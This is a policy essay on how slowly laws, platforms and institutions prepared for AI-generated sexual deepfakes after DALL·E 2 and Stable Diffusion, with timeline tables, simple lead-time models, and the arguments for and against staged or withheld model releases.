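Organisations that control their own websites could respond much faster than legislatures. Reddit acted against sexual images from Stable Diffusion within two days because it already had a rule that covered them. Getty Images, a stock-photo company, stopped accepting AI-generated pictures on 21 September 2022, five and a half months after OpenAI's demonstration. It cited copyright concerns, so the ban protected against deception only incidentally.

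Child-protection groups took somewhat longer. In February 2023, around the time the Internet Watch Foundation began its monitoring, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children launched a free service like StopNCII for people who were under 18 in the image. The service accepted AI-generated images from the start.

News organisations needed rules for their own staff as well as ways to check other people's pictures. In August 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat anything from generative AI as unvetted source material. That October, the luxury brand Leica began selling the first camera that could sign its photographs as genuine. It arrived after 19 months, but it was far too expensive for most photographers.

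Schools have been among the slowest to prepare, although many victims are pupils. The Biden administration's 2024 rules on sex discrimination in education treated sharing AI-generated intimate images as a possible form of harassment. The rules took effect in about half the states that August, and a federal court struck them down five months later, in January 2025. Schools could still discipline the pupils responsible under their own rules.

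### Preparation times

The next table lists the main national and EU measures, with times in months from OpenAI's demonstration on 6 April 2022. A negative number means that work on the measure began before the demonstration.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: labels and consent for deep synthesis | −2 | 8 | 9 |
| England and Wales: crime to share sexual deepfakes | 8 | 19 | 22 |
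| US: crime to publish sexual deepfakes | 26 | 37 | 37 |
| China: detailed labelling rules | 29 | 35 | 41 |
| England and Wales: crime to make sexual deepfakes | 24 | 38 | 46 |
| US: platforms must remove images within 48 hours | 26 | 37 | 49 |
| EU: machine-readable marking | −11 | 26 | 52 (new systems), 56 (older ones) |
| EU: ban on undressing tools and abuse-image generators | 47 | 51 | 56 |
| UK: crime to possess or supply abuse-image generators | 35 | 49 | Not by month 52 |

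(The EU's proposal date is for the AI Act as a whole, since the marking duty came later. In the American rows, it is the date of the bill that passed. Earlier bills had failed, including one that Representative Joseph Morelle introduced in 2023.)

Preparation time has three parts:

*P* = *s* + *a* + *e*

Here *s* is the time before someone makes a formal proposal, *a* is the time from proposal to adoption, and *e* is the time from adoption until the measure applies. For both the American criminal law and the EU's ban on undressing tools, most of the delay came before the formal proposal. For the American law, *s* was 26 months, *a* was 11 and *e* was zero. For the EU ban, *s* was 47 months, and *a* and *e* together were 9.

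The EU's marking duty is the main exception. The Commission proposed the AI Act before DALL·E 2 existed, but the Act covered so many other subjects that it took over three years to adopt, and companies then had two more years to comply.

### What a longer lead would have covered

Suppose that these dates stay fixed and only the arrival date of a comparable open model changes. The table below shows what would have been in force when that model arrived, in addition to the laws and services of April 2022.

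| Lead | Open model arrives | New laws and rules in force | Other preparations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | September 2022 | None | None of those dated here |
| 12 months | April 2023 | China's deep synthesis rules | Getty's ban, removal service for minors |
| 24 months | April 2024 | Also the sharing offence in England and Wales | Also the Associated Press's rules, first signing camera |
| 36 months | April 2025 | No further measures from the table above | Few further changes |

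A three-year lead would have covered only two more of the measures in the first table than a five-month lead. The American criminal law came about six weeks after a three-year lead would have ended. American states also passed many laws in this period, so the table understates what some victims would have gained. But a lead would have had to last 56 months to cover the EU's ban, and even that might not have covered all of Britain's.

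An earlier start would have helped much more than a longer lead. If legislators had proposed each measure on the day of OpenAI's demonstration and worked at the speed they actually did, the EU's ban would have applied after 9 months, the American criminal law after 11, the two English offences after 14 and 22, and the American platform duties after 23. All five would have applied before a two-year lead ended.

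That calculation is optimistic, because proposals don't always move at the same speed. The EU's ban was quick partly because a bill to amend the AI Act was already going through the institutions. An early proposal can also fail, as Morelle's bill did.

### Would a quiet lead have produced any laws?

The calculation for longer leads also assumes that legislators respond when a capability is demonstrated, but many seem to respond to harm instead. The EU's preamble cites the "widespread use" of abusive systems as a reason for the ban, which the Council added about ten weeks after the mass abuse through Grok began. Cruz introduced his bill after sexual deepfakes had spread through American schools. If nobody outside a leading lab had been able to make such pictures, legislators might have faced much less pressure to pass either law.

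Let *m* again be the time from open release to the first documented abuse, and let *r* be the time from that abuse to a law in force. For a law that waits for harm,

*P* = *L* + *m* + *r*

and the shortfall is

*P* − *L* = *m* + *r*

On this assumption, the shortfall does not depend on the lead time *L*. For the American criminal law, *m* was about zero and *r* about 33 months, so victims would have waited that long for the law whether the lead had been five months or five years. If legislators had responded to the demonstration instead, the shortfall would have been 37 − *L* months, and a lead of just over three years would have removed it.

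China and the EU both began their rules before DALL·E 2, so legislators can act before a particular model appears. They probably weren't relying on foresight alone, because deepfake videos had been in the news since 2017. Virginia, Texas and California had also passed their laws in response to those cruder fakes. Legislators can therefore respond to lesser harms in time to have a law in place for greater ones.

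Image generators might have caused visible harm even during a long lead. Grok, a hosted model, caused enough to alarm legislators without any release of weights. Older undressing tools would also have kept harming people.

Early harm also does not guarantee a quick response. Eshoo described abuse of Stable Diffusion within a month of its release, but Cruz did not introduce the bill that became law until 21 months later. By then many more people had become victims, and some were famous or had testified in public.

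Some preparations don't depend on either trigger. Britain's ban on pseudo-photographs applied to AI images about three decades after Parliament passed it, because the law described the harmful picture and not the software of the day. Reddit's rule worked the same way. If a legislature had used even the 138 days before Stable Diffusion's release to check whether its laws covered synthetic images, it would have found most of the gaps it later took years to close.

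## Arguments for and against slowing the spread

Governments made almost no use of the 138 days before Stable Diffusion's release, but some critics still argue that developers should have given them more time. A lab can slow the spread of a capability by publishing less, publishing later, or not building the model at all. People had been arguing about this since 2019, when OpenAI deliberately delayed the release of a language model.

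### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the largest "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as CSET recounts. It released the other three in May, August and November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

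Outsiders replicated GPT-2 before the nine months were over. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, was working on a copy by early June, according to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He announced that he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI's policy, but decided to keep it private after talking to OpenAI and others.

Two master's students at Brown University did publish theirs that August, six months after the announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released its own largest version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had never worked on language models before. They reused much of the code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. The students argued that many others could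 do the same, and that people needed large models to detect generated text.

OpenAI's findings on GPT-2 were mixed. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The largest version scored 6.91, the next 6.72 and the one below that 6.07, and OpenAI took the small difference between the top two as a reason to publish the largest. Its detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. As with pictures, the problem is false alarms. If one text in 100 is generated, 84% of the texts flagged by a 95% accurate detector will be false alarms, compared with 9% for a 99.9% accurate one.

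OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This could mean that the delay worked or that there was little danger to begin with. The second explanation seems more likely, because the Brown students' copy had been public for over two months by then. OpenAI acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models even if it did not release them.

OpenAI was more encouraged by how other developers had behaved. Hugging Face and the Grover team had also adopted staged releases, and OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Many machine learning researchers had suspected that OpenAI's own staged release was a publicity stunt, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

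GPT-2 was too reassuring a precedent for image models. Nine months after its announcement, misuse was still hard to find, but people were using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people within days.

### Did DALL·E 2 invite its copies?

In late 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three researchers at MIT, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that OpenAI shared the blame for what people did with Stable Diffusion. Their argument has five steps:

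1. Showing that something is possible makes it easier for others to fund and attempt, even if the developer reveals nothing about the method.
2. OpenAI showed that realistic text-to-image generation was possible and also described much of its method.
3. It could have foreseen copies, because others had already copied its language model GPT-3.
4. Safeguards on one model achieve little once a comparable model without them is available.
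5. OpenAI therefore shares responsibility for the resulting harm with Stability AI, which released the copy, and Hugging Face, which hosted it.

They credited OpenAI for its safeguards and knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive pictures from DALL·E 2. But they complained that its risk document barely mentioned copies. This was slightly unfair, since Vox had quoted OpenAI's admission in the document that a preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". Still, the admission supports their case for shared responsibility, because it shows that OpenAI saw the danger and went ahead with the preview.

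The argument is weakest on how much difference the demonstration of DALL·E 2 made to Stable Diffusion, whose central method was public four months before anyone outside OpenAI's circle had seen DALL·E 2. Casper and colleagues note that Stability AI named DALL·E 2 as a principal inspiration, but the company might have built much the same model without it.

The first DALL·E is a better example of a demonstration that led others to build copies. OpenAI showed only sample images, but the names of DALL·E Mini, ruDALL-E and minDALL-E leave little doubt that their developers got the idea from it. By April 2022 there was much less need to prove that the concept worked, so withholding DALL·E 2 would probably have delayed others less than withholding the first.

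Several commenters on the essay doubted that the harm justified restrictions. One asked whether image models would victimise as few as 100 people a year. That figure looks far too low, since the essay had cited a count of about 15,000 deepfakes online in 2019, and a single later case in Spain had 20 known victims. Another commenter had used Stable Diffusion for a week and thought Photoshop was probably still easier for making a realistic fake. That may have been true for a beginner that autumn, but Casper replied that new tools were quickly making it easier.

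Another objection was that people also use cameras for sex crimes, and society punishes the crimes without restricting cameras. One commenter wanted to outlaw both making and sharing sexual deepfakes, although an official British review had recommended that making them stay legal. England and Wales eventually banned both.

### What a delay is worth

Casper and colleagues accept that generators capable of such abuse were probably inevitable, but "not this soon". They argue that even a delay gives regulation and safety work a better chance of keeping up.

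Suppose abuse does harm at a rate of *h* per month before a law is in force, and at a lower rate *g* afterwards. From the model's release up to some distant date, the total harm is

*h* × (months without the law) + *g* × (months with the law)

If the law's date is fixed and falls after the model's release, delaying the model by a month avoids one month of harm at the higher rate, *h*. If legislators wait for visible harm before they act, the law also arrives a month later, and the delay saves only *g*. So a delay helps even without preparation, though preparation increases the benefit.

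The delay also deprives users of a month of the model's benefits. Casper and colleagues saw no fundamental social benefit in general image generators apart from entertainment. One commenter replied that someone in the 1910s could have dismissed film the same way, as entertainment that helped propagandists. Another commenter expected image models to be useful in education. The case for delay is therefore strongest for features that abusers need and most other users don't, such as realistic pictures of a particular private person. Casper and colleagues similarly recommend narrower models that users can't easily adapt to other purposes.

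### "Someone else will publish it"

Developers often say that holding back is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should disregard this possibility when making decisions and instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose *n* developers have a good enough model, and each has an independent probability *q* of publishing its weights within a year. The chance that none of them does is

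(1 − *q*)^*n*

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that none of them publishes is 59% with 5 developers and 0.5% with 50. If one of the 50 commits to never publishing, that rises only to 0.6%. If all 50 adopt a norm that lowers each developer's chance of publishing to 1%, it rises to about 60%. A developer can therefore be right that its own restraint would achieve almost nothing, even though restraint by everyone would achieve a lot.

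However, the norm works only if nearly everyone follows it. With GPT-2, Leahy and Hugging Face both held back, but the Brown students still released a copy. Falling training costs make this harder by increasing *n*. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is a good way to choose a norm, but a developer who follows it alone may give up the benefits of publishing without protecting anyone.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider the chance that attackers would discover the knowledge themselves. The people who gain most from a publication can use it but could not have produced it, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone depends on what the developer publishes. A paper helps skilled teams, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. OpenAI's paper on DALL·E 2 was useful to companies like Kakao Brain, while Stable Diffusion's weights were useful to anyone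 with a gaming graphics card, including most potential abusers.

### Why a fake picture is unlike a software flaw

Many defences of open publication draw on computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find, usually after warning the software's maker. Aaron Gokaslan of Brown University told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay between warning and publication is often only about a month, and on that basis he criticised OpenAI's much longer delay.

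Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing flaws in computer security often helps defenders, for reasons that don't apply to AI. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of computers. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Some weaknesses outside AI are also much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems used in offices and hotels, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems building by building.

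AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Trust in photographs is also too useful to abandon. A newspaper can check its pictures more carefully, but a population that distrusted every photograph would also reject genuine ones.

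The comparison with software flaws fits sexual fakes even less well. The harm is that other people can see a humiliating picture, and publishing a model can't lead to a fix for that.

Publication could most plausibly help defenders by improving detection, but forgers can use detectors too. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on many new examples. OpenAI released its GPT-2 detector knowing that this would help some people evade it. Defenders also don't necessarily need a model's weights. In May 2019, six months before publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI released a basic detector and a collection of texts generated by its larger models. A lab could likewise release generated pictures and a basic detector while withholding the weights of its image model.

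Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a model could fail their test and still be worth releasing.

### What open models add to the risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open models. They worked through the steps for digitally altered intimate images:

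| Step | Their answer for intimate images |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals or online groups make fakes of public figures and people they know |
| Existing risk without open models | Photoshop fakes, and a Telegram bot that used older methods to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Existing defences | Platforms can remove images, with help from StopNCII, but the older tools also run at home |
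| Evidence of added risk | Open models need less skill, can depict a chosen person, and have safeguards that users can avoid; several incidents have caused clear harm |
| Ease of defence | Stopping the spread of general models is not feasible, but removing specialised models and finished images is |
| Uncertainty | People will keep misusing models already released, and may move to small or encrypted services |

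They judged the marginal risk "considerable" and plausible defences hard. For software that searches for security flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. (That was in February 2024, two years before Anthropic announced its much more capable Mythos model.)

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. The exception, a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues on child sexual abuse imagery, found that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion and its successors. Image models are therefore among the few cases where there was already good evidence that open release had added to the harm.

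Stable Diffusion added a lot compared with older editing tools, but how much it added compared with a hosted model depends on that model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer, and the mass abuse of Grok in January 2026 supports their warning.

One weakness of assessing marginal risk that matters for lead time is that every release changes the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each raise the harm by 10%, none of them looks alarming alone, but together they multiply it by about 2.6. A developer that compares each model only with the last one could miss the total. OpenAI described "marginal risks" when it assessed the image generation in GPT-4o.

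The other weakness is timing. In July 2022, there could be no evidence of abuse from Stable Diffusion's public weights, because the weights weren't public yet. Evidence appeared within days of the leak, too late to recall the file. A developer who applies the six steps before a release therefore has to rely on forecasts, tests and the record of similar models. Kapoor and colleagues also state that their method doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

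### Adaptation buffers

Even if the spread can't be stopped, the lead gives people time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. She considers using this time to build defences more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the capability from spreading.

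Toner's argument is mainly about AI that could help people hack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons. For it to work for images, four things have to be true:

1. Nobody can keep the capability from spreading at an acceptable cost.
2. There is a usable interval before it spreads.
3. Defences exist that people can put in place during that interval.
4. Somebody starts on them at the beginning.

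Limits on the spread of image generation would almost certainly be hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were enforceable, up to a point, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. A government that tried to control the gaming cards and pictures needed for an image model would have to monitor a great many ordinary people. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that restrictions get less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block good uses along with bad ones.

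There is also an interval before the capability spreads, but it has been as short as five months. Toner's conclusion doesn't rule out trying to lengthen it. A lab can't prevent the spread by keeping its weights private, but it delays the spread if other capable developers do the same, which gives people more of the time Toner wants them to use.

Whether a defence is available depends on the threat. Software is probably the best case, because a good patch removes the flaw. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that letting defenders use a powerful model first gives them time to find flaws, fix them and distribute the patches before attackers get the same capability. Fixing flaws still takes longer than finding them, because a bad patch can do a lot of damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

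The defences against sexual fakes reduce the harm but do not make the attack impossible. All of them could have been ready sooner, and the long record of late proposals shows that the fourth condition failed most clearly.

### Who has to act, and on what warning

No single organisation can put all the defences against image abuse in place, whereas a software company can often fix its own product. Legislators have to define the crime, police have to learn to investigate it, platforms have to staff their removal services, and schools need a procedure for handling pupils' reports of fakes. Each can reasonably think another should act first, and none gets a deadline when a lab demonstrates a new model.

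The leading lab is best placed to warn others so they can start preparing, because it knows about the capability first. OpenAI's outside testers saw DALL·E 2 early, but testers look for flaws in a model and have no power to change the law. A useful warning would go to people who can act on it, such as hotlines, large platforms, detector builders and the officials who draft criminal law. The lab would describe what the model can do with pictures of real people, include samples, and estimate when others will be able to do the same. The estimate would be rough, but "probably within a year, and possibly within months" would have been enough for a legislature to start checking its definitions.

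Such warnings can get attention. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave major companies early access to Mythos. The companies warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure, and officials who had favoured light regulation began to show interest in restrictions. But those companies had a great deal to lose themselves. The people most at risk from sexual fakes are usually private individuals, so a lab would have to seek out organisations that speak for them.

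A private warning also partly avoids the problem that Casper and colleagues describe, because it doesn't show every competitor what is possible. But legislators can't easily build public support for a law against something they aren't allowed to discuss. A lab could start with a private warning and make it public when it demonstrates the model.

A developer about to publish weights has an even stronger reason to warn people, since it can't take the model back. Solaiman counts 12 days between Stable Diffusion's first hosted release and the leak of its weights. That was enough time to warn a hotline, but hardly enough for the hotline to act on the warning. Serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years, according to Solaiman, and the stages of a release have no standard length.

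### Who holds power during a long lead

A long lead leaves decisions about a powerful tool with the few companies that have it. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model decides alone what users may make with it. When OpenAI blocked pictures of public figures in 2022, it blocked satire as well as deception. An open model lets newspapers and artists make a different choice, but it also lets abusers do so.

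Kapoor and colleagues argue that openness also helps small companies compete, lets people adapt models to neglected languages, and allows researchers to repeat each other's experiments. They add that many kinds of research also require the training data, which developers often keep private, and that open models do little about the concentration of power among chip makers. The Foundation for American Innovation had gone further in 2022, welcoming cheap open models as the end of an era in which whoever owned the most computers would win.

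Casper and colleagues want to slow the spread, but they also distrust the leading labs. They reject the idea that a responsible company should race to build very powerful AI first and then look after it for everyone, because nobody should trust a handful of executives with that much power. They argue that copying doesn't solve this, because it adds only a few more companies to the group in control and speeds up the race. They would prefer labs to do less work on risky capabilities, so that there is no lead for anyone to abuse.

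This worry is more serious for AI that could give its owner a decisive advantage than for image generation. Several companies also offer hosted image models better than the best open one, so a long lead over people with home computers doesn't have to mean a monopoly. Users can choose between these companies, though all of them could refuse the same request.

The leader's control over information may matter more for preparedness. While a model is private, outsiders know only what its developer tells them or lets them test, and OpenAI turned down the researchers who asked to study the first DALL·E. Governments need independent experts to check a lab's warning if they are going to act on it. A lab can give those experts access to the model without publishing the weights, but someone outside the lab should have a say in choosing them.
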